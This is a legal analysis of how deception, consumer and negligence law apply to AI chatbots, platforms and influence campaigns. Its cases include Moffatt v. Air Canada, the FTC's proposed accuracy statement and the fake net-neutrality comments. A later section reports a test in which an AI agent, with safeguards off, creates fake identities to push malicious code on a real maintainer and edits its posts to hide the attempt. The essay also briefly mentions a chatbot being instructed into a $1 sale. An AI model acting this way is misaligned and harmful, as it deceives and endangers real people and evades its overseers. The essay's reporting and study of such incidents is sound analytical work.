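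The FTC may not need such a broad theory. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 did not bar scam victims' claim that Meta had broken its promise to combat scam advertisements, though it did bar their other claims, including negligence. That year, a California judge also refused to dismiss a suit against Meta by Andrew Forrest, an Australian mining billionaire whose likeness had appeared in fake investment advertisements on Facebook. The judge reasoned that Meta's advertising tools might have helped shape the advertisements' content. That argument grows stronger as platforms offer to write text and generate pictures for advertisers.

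Over-removal is the main practical objection. Suppose a platform would make $100 from a new advertiser, and would owe the full $53,088 if the advertiser turned out to be an impersonator. It would lose money on average by accepting anyone with more than about one chance in 530 of being a fraud:

$100 ÷ $53,088 ≈ 0.19%

The risk that a platform would turn away hundreds of honest businesses to avoid one scammer is exaggerated, because civil penalties depend on the platform's knowledge and courts rarely impose the maximum. But platforms do withdraw services in response to legal risk, and new firms with no history would suffer most if platforms began turning businesses away. When Congress removed Section 230 protection for some sex-trafficking claims in 2018, Craigslist closed its entire American personals section within days.

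Smaller sites also object to the cost, since Google can afford to verify millions of advertisers and a local classified site cannot. Targeted News Service reports that the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, warned the FTC of harm to small businesses and to Section 230. A second Targeted News Service report says NetChoice, another trade group, urged the agency to reject platform liability for other people's scams. The cost to small sites is a reason to set a size threshold. The Digital Services Act exempts most companies with fewer than 50 staff from its extra duties for online platforms, and the UK duty depends on what is proportionate.

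The Association for Competitive Technology took a more moderate position. Targeted News Service reports that it asked the FTC to limit liability to platforms that know about a scam and to create a safe harbour that would protect platforms that follow specified steps. This partly overlaps with EPIC's position, because EPIC's ban on selling to impersonators would apply only to confirmed ones. The two groups would still have to agree on how thoroughly a platform must investigate before an impersonator counts as confirmed.

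Congress could avoid the argument about Section 230 by legislating, as it did for intimate images shared without consent. Since May 19, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act has required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request (FTC 2026, testimony to the Senate). If the FTC acts alone, it must still publish a draft, take comments again and offer a hearing before adopting a rule. The original Impersonation Rule took just over 27 months from the first notice to its effective date. At the same pace, a rule for platforms would take effect in about January 2029, and the platforms would almost certainly challenge it in court.

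## Treating an AI system's output as its company's own statement

Cases against platforms are difficult because somebody else made the deceptive claim. When a company's own chatbot misleads a customer, there is often nobody else to blame. Suppose the marketplace adds a shopping assistant, which wrongly tells a customer that the sleep supplement is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. No seller or user wrote that answer, so on one view the marketplace itself has made a false claim, just as if an employee had typed the same words. The FTC would then not need to argue that the marketplace helped others to deceive, although the marketplace might still invoke Section 230.

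### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is a Canadian dispute over a few hundred dollars. As Hong and Foster recount in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149 (CanLII)*, Jake Moffatt went to Air Canada's website on November 11, 2022, to book a last-minute flight to Toronto after a death in the family. Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It answered that customers could apply for them before the flight or within 90 days after it, and linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. Moffatt paid the full fare and applied for a partial refund on November 17.

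DWW's *BC Tribunal Finds Air Canada Liable for Inaccurate Advice* reports that the linked page contradicted the chatbot. Air Canada did not grant the fare retroactively, so it refused the refund. The airline later admitted in correspondence that the chatbot had used "misleading words", as Business Law Today recounts, but its representative pointed out that the correct page had been one click away. Moffatt claimed $880 (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars) at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes.

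Air Canada argued that Moffatt had not followed the proper procedure and could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Low (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, highlights Rivers's answer that a chatbot "is still just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site. Rivers also saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

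The legal claim was negligent misrepresentation. According to the law firm Lerners, Moffatt had to prove that the airline owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Rivers found for Moffatt on every point. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) gives the damages as $650.88. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to $812.02.

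Lawyers disagree about how much the case matters. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as an incremental step from earlier decisions about pre-programmed tools, while Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Both descriptions seem fair. The ruling binds no court, and Air Canada did not explain how its chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot nearly three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have relied on scripted answers. But Rivers's reasoning doesn't depend on the type of software. A wrong answer about refunds costs the customer the same whether an employee wrote it in advance or a model generated it.

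Moffatt had to show that the airline was careless, as well as that the chatbot's answer was attributable to it. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might therefore defeat a negligence claim over a rare error. It could still have deceived the customer under Section 5, which doesn't require carelessness, although the FTC would be very unlikely to bring a case for one passenger.

A company does not have to honour everything a customer can get its chatbot to produce. In December 2023 a man instructed a California Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree with anything he said, then got it to accept his offer of one dollar for a new Tahoe. He knew what he was doing. The deception test protects consumers who act reasonably, as Moffatt did in asking an ordinary question and believing a plausible answer.

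### Laws that stop a company from blaming its AI

Some American states have ruled out Air Canada's defence by statute. Under Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024, a business accused of breaking the state's consumer protection laws cannot defend itself by arguing that generative AI made the unlawful statement or act. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, applies to civil claims more generally and bars a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

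These laws remove an excuse but do not create a new offence. The claimant must still prove that the company broke some other law, and AB 316 expressly allows a defendant to dispute causation and foreseeability, or to show that others were partly at fault. If the supplement company's AI agent invented reviewers, the company could not argue that the agent had acted on its own, but it could still try to show that nobody could have foreseen that the agent would do so.

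The statutes probably make little difference to a case like Moffatt's, which the customer won without relying on a statute. They may matter more as companies let software negotiate, advertise and buy with less supervision, because it will then often be true that nobody at the company chose the outcome.

### What attorneys general have alleged about chatbots

State attorneys general began applying general consumer laws to chatbot conversations in 2025. In June, Utah sued Snap, which runs Snapchat, partly over its My AI chatbot. The complaint cited a test in which a user posed as a 15-year-old and received advice on hiding the smell of alcohol and marijuana. In August, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton began investigating Meta and Character.AI, a service that lets users talk to invented characters. Paxton was concerned that some chatbots posed as licensed mental health professionals and made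 up qualifications.

In December 2025, more than forty attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Google, Meta and other AI companies about "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, meaning answers that flatter users or encourage false beliefs. In January 2026, Kentucky sued Character.AI, alleging that the company had presented its chatbots as harmless entertainment while they exposed children to sexual content and encouraged them to harm themselves.

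The Texas allegation fits deception law best. A chatbot that says "I am a licensed therapist" is making a false factual claim, and a distressed person may well act on it. Advice on hiding the smell of alcohol is harmful but may be accurate, so Utah also had to rely on arguments about unfair conduct and about how Snap had described the product's safety. Cases about harmful advice come close to product liability, the law on dangerous goods. All these actions are better evidence of what attorneys general think the law covers than of what a court would decide.

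### False claims about an AI product

The FTC's earlier AI cases mostly concerned what people at a company had claimed about their software. DoNotPay sold subscriptions to what it called "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000, and the final order dates from January 2025 (Sayyed, 2026, *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*).

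Workado advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. According to the FTC, independent testing put its accuracy on general writing at 53 per cent, little better than chance. An order that became final in August 2025 required the company to stop making accuracy claims without good evidence, but the company paid nothing.

Neither case required a new legal theory. Marketing staff wrote the claims, every customer saw the same words, and the FTC could compare the claims with test results. Sayyed, a former director of the FTC's policy planning office, says traditional deception analysis applies "without modification" to an express, falsifiable claim about what an AI product can do.

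A chatbot's false statements are harder to investigate than a company's claims about its product. The wording may differ in every conversation, the company may never read it, and a regulator may need thousands of transcripts to learn whether an error was isolated or part of a pattern. A company can also be liable for these statements without having advertised the chatbot as accurate. Air Canada was liable although Moffatt did not rely on any such promise. The case against DoNotPay, by contrast, concerned the company's claims about its software, so the FTC could have charged it even if every document the software had produced so far happened to be sound.

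### The deployer and the developer

Air Canada deployed the chatbot, and the tribunal did not need to know who had built it. That is sensible from the customer's point of view. The airline decided to use a machine to answer questions about fares, which saved on staff, and it knew its own refund rules. A model's developer usually does not know what an airline charges bereaved passengers and cannot correct the answer when the rule changes.

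Several companies may be behind one chatbot. The Chevrolet dealer had bought its chatbot from a marketing software firm, which had built it on OpenAI's model. If the chatbot had misled an honest buyer, the dealer would have been the natural defendant, because the car and the website were the dealer's. The dealer could then have tried to recover its loss from the software firm under their contract. Any claim against OpenAI would have needed further grounds, such as a false assurance about how the model would perform or a defect that OpenAI had hidden.

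A developer that runs its own service is in the same position as Air Canada. OpenAI builds the model behind ChatGPT and offers it to the public, so it has no separate deployer to blame for a false answer about, for example, ChatGPT's subscription terms. Answers about other subjects differ because many of them have nothing to do with selling anything.

Legislators have started to divide responsibility more explicitly. AB 316 covers both developers and users of AI and leaves the court to apportion fault. Colorado's revised AI law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, covers automated decisions on matters such as jobs, housing and credit. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF (2026), three digital rights groups, explain that the law allocates fault in discrimination cases and limits a developer's liability to uses that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured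 or contracted for. A similar limit would work reasonably well for deception. The developer of a general model would not be liable merely because a supplement company connected the model to a sales page, but the developer might be liable if it had marketed the model as a source of reliable medical advice.

### The FTC's proposed statement on accuracy

In July 2026 the FTC proposed to extend deception law from what companies claim about AI to how they design it. President Trump's executive order of December 2025 required the agency to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models. The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which both sitting commissioners approved for public comment. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the reasoning, which runs roughly as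 follows:

1. AI companies market their systems as problem-solving tools, and so represent, "explicitly and implicitly", that the systems aim for the best output the technology allows.
2. Consumers believe this and rely on AI for help with education, health, money and relationships. They therefore expect accuracy unless somebody tells them otherwise.
3. A company may secretly steer its system towards another aim, for example by training it to distort factual answers in order to correct what the developer sees as "historical injustices".
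4. A consumer who doesn't know about the steering is likely to be misled, whatever the company's motive, so the practice is probably deceptive.

For the first step, the FTC quotes the companies' advertising. PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026) lists Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion". For the second step, the agency cites a *Forbes* column reporting Anthropic research that found over 90 per cent of users do no further fact-checking.

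The theory does not cover every wrong answer. AI models sometimes produce plausible but false statements, usually called hallucinations, which the FTC attributes to the limits of the technology. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) notes that the agency objects to deliberate design choices, not to hallucinations "in and of themselves". The FTC also accepts that a system may pursue several aims at once, and it exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce material that the First Amendment doesn't protect.

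The FTC does not appear to have adopted the statement. The Federal Register still listed it as a proposal at the end of August 2026, a month after comments closed. Even a final version would only interpret Section 5, as the Endorsement Guides do.

### Disclosure and conflicting state laws

A company could avoid the charge by telling users, clearly and conspicuously, what its system is designed to do. The further the design departed from what users expect, the more prominent and persistent the disclosure would have to be. A clause in the terms of service would not be enough. This is the ordinary rule about small print, and Sayyed considers it faithful to the FTC's 1983 statement. Steptoe points out, however, that the FTC gives companies little guidance on what counts as adequate notice.

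The FTC's claim about state laws is much weaker. The agency argues that Colorado's law presses companies to avoid outputs with a disparate impact, meaning a worse effect on one group than another, even when the outputs are accurate. In its view, a company that complied without telling its customers would deceive them. The FTC concludes that federal law overrides such a state law to the extent that they conflict.

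Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF reply that Colorado's law requires documentation and notices, and doesn't order anyone to suppress accuracy. They also point out that the only case the FTC cites on this point, *Schneidewind v. ANR Pipeline*, concerned natural gas, for which Congress had created a detailed federal scheme. Section 5 gives the FTC no comparable control over AI.

Sayyed's simpler and probably decisive answer is that a company can adjust its system to comply with Colorado law and then disclose the adjustment, which the FTC itself says would prevent deception. If a company can obey both laws at once, it is hard to see a conflict. The FTC can safely say only that obeying a state law does not excuse a company from liability for deceiving people.

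In *Comments of the R Street Institute*, written for that free-market think tank, Purnell and Thierer (2026) share the FTC's worry about a patchwork of state rules. They cite a count of more than 1,800 pending AI bills, most of them in the states, but they think Congress has to set the national framework.

### Free speech objections to the proposal

Szóka, Jung and Boulton (2026), in *Comments of TechFreedom*, argue that when an AI system answers a question, its developer is speaking and usually not selling anything, whereas the FTC polices commerce. In 2004 the FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, declined to investigate whether Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced" was deceptive, because that would have required judging the news itself. Szóka and colleagues argue that the FTC also could not have enforced the 1922 *Encyclopedia Americana*'s promise of accuracy and freedom from political or religious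 prejudice.

Purnell and Thierer compare AI systems to video games, which may promote political values without announcing them to buyers. They argue that to enforce its policy, the government would have to compare each company's statements about its ideology with its code and outputs, then decide whether they matched closely enough. *Moody v. NetChoice* supports them to some extent, since the Supreme Court held that the government may not correct what it sees as bias in private speech.

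The best reply is that the FTC can enforce a specific promise without choosing between opinions. Suppose a developer advertises that its assistant gives the official crime figures, but internal documents show that it trained the assistant to understate a city's murder rate. A court could compare the answer with the official figures and would not have to decide what a balanced account of crime looks like. The critics accept part of this. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF agree that ordinary deception law may apply when a company secretly designs its product to do something other than what it claims. Szóka and colleagues accept that product advice shaped by a hidden financial interest may be deceptive. If the supplement company secretly paid the marketplace to have its assistant recommend the pills, hardly anyone would call the FTC's case censorship.

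The reply is much weaker for contested questions. *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026), by the technology law firm ZwillGen, describes asking three chatbots to name the three most influential Americans of the 20th century. All three chose Franklin Roosevelt and Martin Luther King. ChatGPT added Albert Einstein while Claude and Gemini added Henry Ford, and no regulator could say which list was accurate.

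A developer that defends an AI system's answers as its own free speech can hardly call an answer somebody else's when it misleads a customer about a price. The First Amendment may still protect an answer about history, but in a commercial setting the free speech argument supports Rivers's conclusion in *Moffatt* that the company was responsible for what its chatbot told a customer.

The required disclosure raises a separate problem. The government can generally make businesses disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information, but a notice that a company puts ideology above accuracy would be an admission of wrongdoing. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF suggest that a law requiring companies to publish their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question, would have a better chance in court. The prompts already exist, so nobody would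 have to characterise them. Publishing them would reveal some steering, but not bias the developer introduced through training.

Supporters of the proposal want it to go further. FDD's *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), from a foreign policy think tank, argues that people rely on AI answers instead of checking sources, so a hidden influence on those answers may be a material omission. It calls for companies to tell users when an answer relies heavily on the state media of hostile governments, and compares this to the duty to disclose a paid endorsement. The comparison is appealing when a chatbot has looked up and cited a particular article. It is less useful when the influence comes from training data, because the source of a model's sentence is often harder to identify than a payment to an endorser.

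### Objections about evidence, vagueness and authority

Sayyed's objections may be the most damaging, because Sayyed accepts that AI companies can deceive people in this way and tests the proposal against the FTC's own 1983 statement. When an implied claim is not reasonably clear from an advertisement, the FTC needs outside evidence, such as a survey, that consumers took the advertisement to make that claim, and it offers none here. Slogans such as "Meet your thinking partner" are the sort of vague boast that the FTC normally ignores. The fact-checking figure may show that people rely on AI answers, but not what they believe about how developers train the models. The FTC's only support for the "historical injustices" example is a news story about an employee's remarks.

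The FTC could fix most of this by surveying users, or by bringing a case against one company over its own advertisements. A statement about the whole industry is harder to defend because, as Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF observe, Anthropic and xAI make noticeably different promises. A buyer may choose between them for that reason.

The policy's vagueness is harder to fix. The FTC concedes in a footnote that the line between bias and legitimate design "may be difficult to draw". Its examples of bad steering mostly concern left-wing aims, while it exempts safety measures that may also frustrate a user without warning. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF fear selective enforcement. They point out that Grok at one point kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and say that the FTC took no action against xAI. Sayyed proposes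 limiting the policy to things a court can check, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint or consulted the sources it named. That would remove many of the political disputes, but it would also remove most of what attracted the proposal's supporters.

The critics also doubt that the FTC can legally set a national standard of accuracy, because Congress never clearly gave it power over what AI systems should say. The FTC can answer that it is only describing how it would apply an existing ban, and that a judge will decide whether it is right. That answer is sound as long as the agency drops its claim to override state laws. But even an unsound policy can influence companies that would rather change a product than pay for an investigation.

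### Steering and known error

The FTC's distinction between steering and hallucination may also be hard to maintain. ZwillGen points out that developers influence how often a model outputs a guess instead of "I don't know." Users want both answers and accuracy, but a model that answers more questions can be less accurate, so the error rate is also partly a design choice.

Suppose one assistant gives dangerous advice about combining medicines in 20 of every 1,000 answers because its developer wanted it to sound helpful. Another gives such advice in one of every 1,000 because its developer secretly steered it towards a sponsor's products. The FTC's proposal is aimed at the second assistant, even though the first endangers 20 times as many people.

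Sayyed defends the distinction as a sensible limit. Every AI model makes mistakes, and if each one were illegal, nobody could offer a chatbot. A company that promises only to try has not broken its promise when it fails. This argument is persuasive for occasional, unpredictable errors, but less so when the company knows, and its customers do not, that its system often gets a particular kind of question wrong. Intent is irrelevant under the 1983 deception test, so not having intended the errors cannot be a complete defence.

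A company can already be held liable for such errors in several ways, without treating every hallucination as an offence. If it advertises a level of accuracy, it needs evidence, as in the Workado case. In 2024 Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold AI software to hospitals, over a claim that its product produced fewer than one "severe hallucination" in 100,000. If the error concerns the company's own goods or prices, it is a false statement to a customer, whatever caused it. If the company knows of a serious failure and doesn't disclose it, the FTC could argue that it has left out a material fact. The FTC could also bring an unfairness charge, which would be strongest where an inexpensive fix existed, such as having the assistant refer questions about combining medicines to a pharmacist.

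Companies will usually defend themselves by pointing to the notice under the chat box that AI can make mistakes. Such warnings helped OpenAI in May 2025, when a Georgia court ruled for it in a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host who ChatGPT had falsely said was accused of embezzlement. The judge also relied on the fact that the journalist who received the answer had not believed it. But if the FTC would reject a general disclaimer as a cure for steering, it is hard to see why it should accept one for an error that the company knows about in detail and the customer has no reason to suspect.

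Under the FTC's proposal, some behaviour could count as either undisclosed steering or a technical limitation. For example, a model trained on users' approval may learn to flatter them, and so agree with a user's mistaken belief about an illness. The developer chose to reward approval but did not choose the false answer. Attorneys general have complained about this kind of output.

A deployer's records of its chatbot's errors may matter more than whether it calls those errors technical failures. Suppose an airline's logs show that its chatbot misstates the refund rule in one of every 50 conversations about refunds. If it has 100,000 of these conversations a year, it can expect to misinform about 2,000 customers annually. The airline might reasonably call the first few wrong answers a technical failure, but not the ones it allows after reading the logs.

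## The case that consumer protection law is too narrow

Consumer protection law suits cases like Moffatt's plane ticket and the supplement example because each involves a product, a business that profits from it and a customer who pays. Critics argue that much of the deception to expect from AI systems won't fit this pattern. It may be aimed at a government decision instead of a purchase, come from software that nobody told to deceive, or injure people who cannot sue under the FTC Act.

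The usual reply is that Section 5 is only the federal part of American deception law. State statutes often cover more conduct, and New York has used its statute against a fraud that involved no sale to the public.

### The fake comments on net neutrality

Net neutrality is the principle that internet providers should treat all content equally, without blocking it, slowing it down or charging to speed it up. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted rules to protect it in 2015. In 2017 the agency proposed repealing them, received more than 22 million public comments, and went ahead with the repeal.

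In WSHU's *AG Scheiderman* (2017), Eric Schneiderman, the attorney general behind Operation Clean Turf, called the tens of thousands of fake comments he had found "akin to identity theft on a massive scale". According to Law & Crime, a May 2021 report by a later attorney general, Letitia James, found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake.

About 8.5 million of the comments came from a broadband industry campaign. Broadband for America, an industry-funded group, spent $4.2 million on it, or about 50 cents a comment, to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. The campaign used lead generators, which are marketing companies that collect potential customers' details. These firms attracted people with offers such as discounted children's films and free trials of "male enhancement" products, and were supposed to ask them at the same time whether they opposed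 net neutrality. Nearly all the firms made up the answers instead. They put comments under the names of real people who had never seen them, including Kenneth Langsam of Nassau County, New York, who had died seven years earlier.

A college student in California apparently used invented names to submit about 7.7 million more comments, in support of net neutrality, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

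James settled with six companies, three in 2021 and three in 2023. Insurance Journal (2023) gives the number of comments each company was responsible for.

| Company | Fake comments to the FCC | Amount paid |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent (2021) | About 4.8 million | $3.7 million |
| Opt-Intelligence (2021) | Over 250,000 | $550,000 |
| React2Media (2021) | About 329,000 | $150,000 |
| LCX (2023) | 1.5 million | $500,000 |
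| Lead ID (2023) | 1.5 million | $30,000 |
| Ifficient (2023) | Over 840,000, obtained from other firms | $85,000 |

Together they paid about $5 million, slightly more than the campaign had cost. The amounts had little to do with the number of comments. Lead ID's payment came to two cents for each consumer whose response it fabricated, while Opt-Intelligence's came to about two dollars a comment. Several of the firms had also worked on other campaigns. LCX, for example, had fabricated the responses behind about 900,000 comments to the Environmental Protection Agency and the federal offshore energy regulator.

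The suppliers paid penalties, but the broadband companies that wanted the comments did not. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reports that James found no evidence that the companies had "direct knowledge of fraud", so she did not find that they had broken New York law. In the cases about fake reviews, by contrast, the seller who benefited was usually the main target.

### What state law added, and where it stops

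According to Fluent's annual report, New York subpoenaed the company in October 2018 under two statutes. Section 349 of the General Business Law bans deceptive acts in the conduct of any business or the supply of any service in the state. Section 63(12) of the Executive Law allows the attorney general to act against repeated or persistent fraud in carrying on a business. Neither statute requires the person deceived to have bought anything.

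Jones Day's *The Investigative Authority of the New York Attorney General* (2016) says that the attorney general's office, and often the courts, interpret the office's powers very broadly. The digital rights group EFF (2026) relied on section 349 when it complained that Google had broken a promise to warn users before giving their data to the government, a promise that has little to do with a purchase. Since February 2026, the attorney general has also been able to enforce section 349 whether or not the conduct was aimed at consumers. The geographical limits are less clear. In the New York case *The Group US Management LLC vs. James, Letitia* (2026), a company under investigation over "Review Management" argued that section 63(12) gave the attorney general no power to investigate restaurants outside the state.

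The reply to the critics therefore works for the lead generators. They were businesses that lied in the course of business, and a state punished them. The FTC might have done the same, because the firms had sold the broadband industry consumer responses that no consumer had given. But that theory treats the industry as the victim, although it got the millions of comments it wanted, and leaves out the harm to the FCC and the public. Fluent did report an FTC demand for information in 2020, but it concerned rewards, telemarketing and privacy. The Pennsylvania Attorney General later brought a case over robocalls and other ordinary consumer complaints.

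The reply does not work for Max Weiss, a Harvard student who apparently was not running a business. In 2019 he used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of the comments the federal website received, and people he asked to tell them apart from human ones did no better than chance. Weiss told the government and withdrew them. One person with a computer had nearly matched the output of a $4.2 million campaign, and the comments would be harder to detect today.

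Deception law mostly stays within commerce for a good reason, which is that extending it further can restrict political advocacy and protected speech. In the 1950s a group of railroads hired a publicity firm to campaign against the trucking industry, and the firm passed off material it had written as the independent views of citizens and civic groups, a practice now called astroturfing. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court disapproved of the method but held that antitrust law did not cover it, because the railroads were trying to influence legislation. Courts have since applied the same principle to other statutes. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. The justices accepted that the government may punish lies told to obtain money, but many false statements that cheat nobody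 are protected speech.

A law that let the FTC police deceptive political campaigns in general would probably fail for the same reason. A ban on submitting comments in real people's names without their consent would be easier to defend, since it protects identifiable victims and applies regardless of the opinion expressed. This ban would cover the industry's 8.5 million comments but not the student's.

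### Influence campaigns run from abroad

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts connected with two foreign propaganda campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* calls the Russian one "Dark Clark" and the Iranian one "Bogus Bylines".

The Russian operators ran an organisation called the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026) in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, they appeared to control it through an invented person and recruited local researchers, who apparently did not know who they were working for. Much of what the center published was these employees' own research. The operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents and, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence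 campaigns*, to update their bosses. Their main aim was to damage Ukraine's reputation, though they also seemed to want to influence politics in Argentina and Bolivia. Some of their claims spread far enough that officials had to deny them.

The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) notes that they posted more after the war between the United States and Iran began. They also used AI to write social media comments in bulk, but these seem to have attracted little attention. OpenAI has better evidence of the campaigns' methods than of their influence, because it can see what its users asked ChatGPT to write but has a less complete view of who read the results.

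The seven invented journalists, like the supplement company's 500 invented customers, exist to make one party's message look independent. But the campaigns were not selling anything, and state law does not help here as it did with the lead generators. New York's statutes still require a business or a service, and American courts cannot hear claims against a foreign government unless an exception applies, such as the one for commercial activity. If a government hired a private firm to run the campaign, an attorney general could perhaps treat the firm like Fluent, provided the firm had some connection with the state.

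Deception law would not make OpenAI liable either. The means and instrumentalities doctrine applies only if somebody violates Section 5, and propaganda with no link to commerce does not violate it. OpenAI closed the accounts under its own policies, and consumer law would not have required it to. Other laws are slightly more relevant. The US Foreign Agents Registration Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government to register and label their material, but operators abroad can easily ignore it.

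### Fake accounts that nobody ordered

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether AI agents could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a protected piece of data. It ran the challenge 122 times on seven models. To measure their full ability, it switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking and allowed the agents to use the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two.

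In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

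AISI concluded that nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and that the deception was "a by-product of pursuing the task". Some of the test instructions contained mistakes that made the challenge look impossible by legitimate means, but the agent also misbehaved in some runs without those mistakes. AISI said it could not be certain when the agent had understood that the people were real.

A follow-up by AISI (2026) examined how failures of alignment, meaning failures to act reliably as intended, had contributed. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model frequently reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models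 from other companies. According to the Record, a smaller model that Anthropic used to summarise Mythos 5's reasoning at one point output a refusal to assist with social engineering. AISI took this as support for the view that the main model's reasoning was deceptive.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Arghire's *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (2026) also says that Anthropic considered the behaviour severe.

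This case has no obvious seller or consumer. AISI ran the agent but was conducting research, and Anthropic supplied the model but had nothing to gain if the maintainer accepted malicious code. The maintainer was reviewing a contribution, not buying anything. The false representation is easier to identify, because each fake account implied that a separate person supported the change and was plainly meant to affect the maintainer's decision.

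The lack of a sale is a bigger obstacle to applying deception law than the fact that nobody ordered the agent to act as it did. If a software company had deployed the same agent to get its own product adopted, the company would not be excused because it didn't intend the deception or, under laws such as California's AB 316, because the agent acted autonomously. State deception law would add little in the actual incident because, despite its wider reach, it still generally applies only when somebody is doing business.

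Criminal law would probably fit the incident worse, because hacking offences usually require a person who acted knowingly or intentionally. Negligence looks more promising, because the claimant must show carelessness and harm but need not be a customer. AISI's own report would be useful evidence, because in it the institute admits that it deliberately allowed internet access, did not reconsider that decision quickly enough as models improved, and had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran.

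But negligence law compensates people for harm, and the maintainer prevented the harm. Deception law can apply to a false claim before anyone loses money, but only if commerce is involved. This incident involved neither commerce nor loss, so neither applied. If the maintainer had accepted the code and it had damaged other people's computers, their owners might have had a claim, although suing a government body would still have been difficult.

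### Injured people and the right to sue

None of the six settlements over the net neutrality comments was designed to compensate the people whose names the firms had used. The companies paid penalties and gave up profits. Cases brought by public authorities often end this way, which is why critics want individuals to be able to sue.

State consumer statutes partly address this. Under New York's section 349, a person can recover actual losses or $50, whichever is greater, and somewhat more if the violation was wilful. Private claimants must still show that the conduct was aimed at consumers, though the attorney general no longer has to. Even if a court allowed the claim, $50 would be a poor remedy for someone who finds a fake comment under a dead parent's name.

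The limits of state consumer law are more serious when somebody is physically hurt. In February 2024, Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. She alleged negligence, a defective product and deceptive practices under Florida law, partly because some of the chatbots had presented themselves as real people or as therapists.

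The defendants argued that the app was a service and that its output was protected speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of proper age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the decision remains a preliminary ruling by one trial judge, but it shows that a family can get past the first stage of a case like this.

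Garcia's deception claim could not have compensated her for her son's death, because Florida's consumer statute expressly excludes claims for personal injury or death. The statute is better suited to recovering money such as a subscription fee. Her negligence and product liability claims could provide compensation for the death.

Consumer law works better than negligence for small financial losses, because courts are generally reluctant to award damages for carelessness that costs somebody only money, unless the parties had a special relationship. A shopper who spent $30 on a useless sleep supplement should rely on consumer law. But if the shopper fell ill because the marketplace's assistant wrongly said that the pills were safe with blood pressure tablets, negligence would be a better claim, as would product liability if a court accepted that the assistant was a product.

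### When a wrong answer is a defective product

Product liability usually helps an injured person more than negligence does, because they often do not have to prove carelessness. If a kettle explodes, the manufacturer may be liable even if its factory was well run. Product liability is harder to apply to a chatbot because the dangerous part may be a sentence rather than a physical component.

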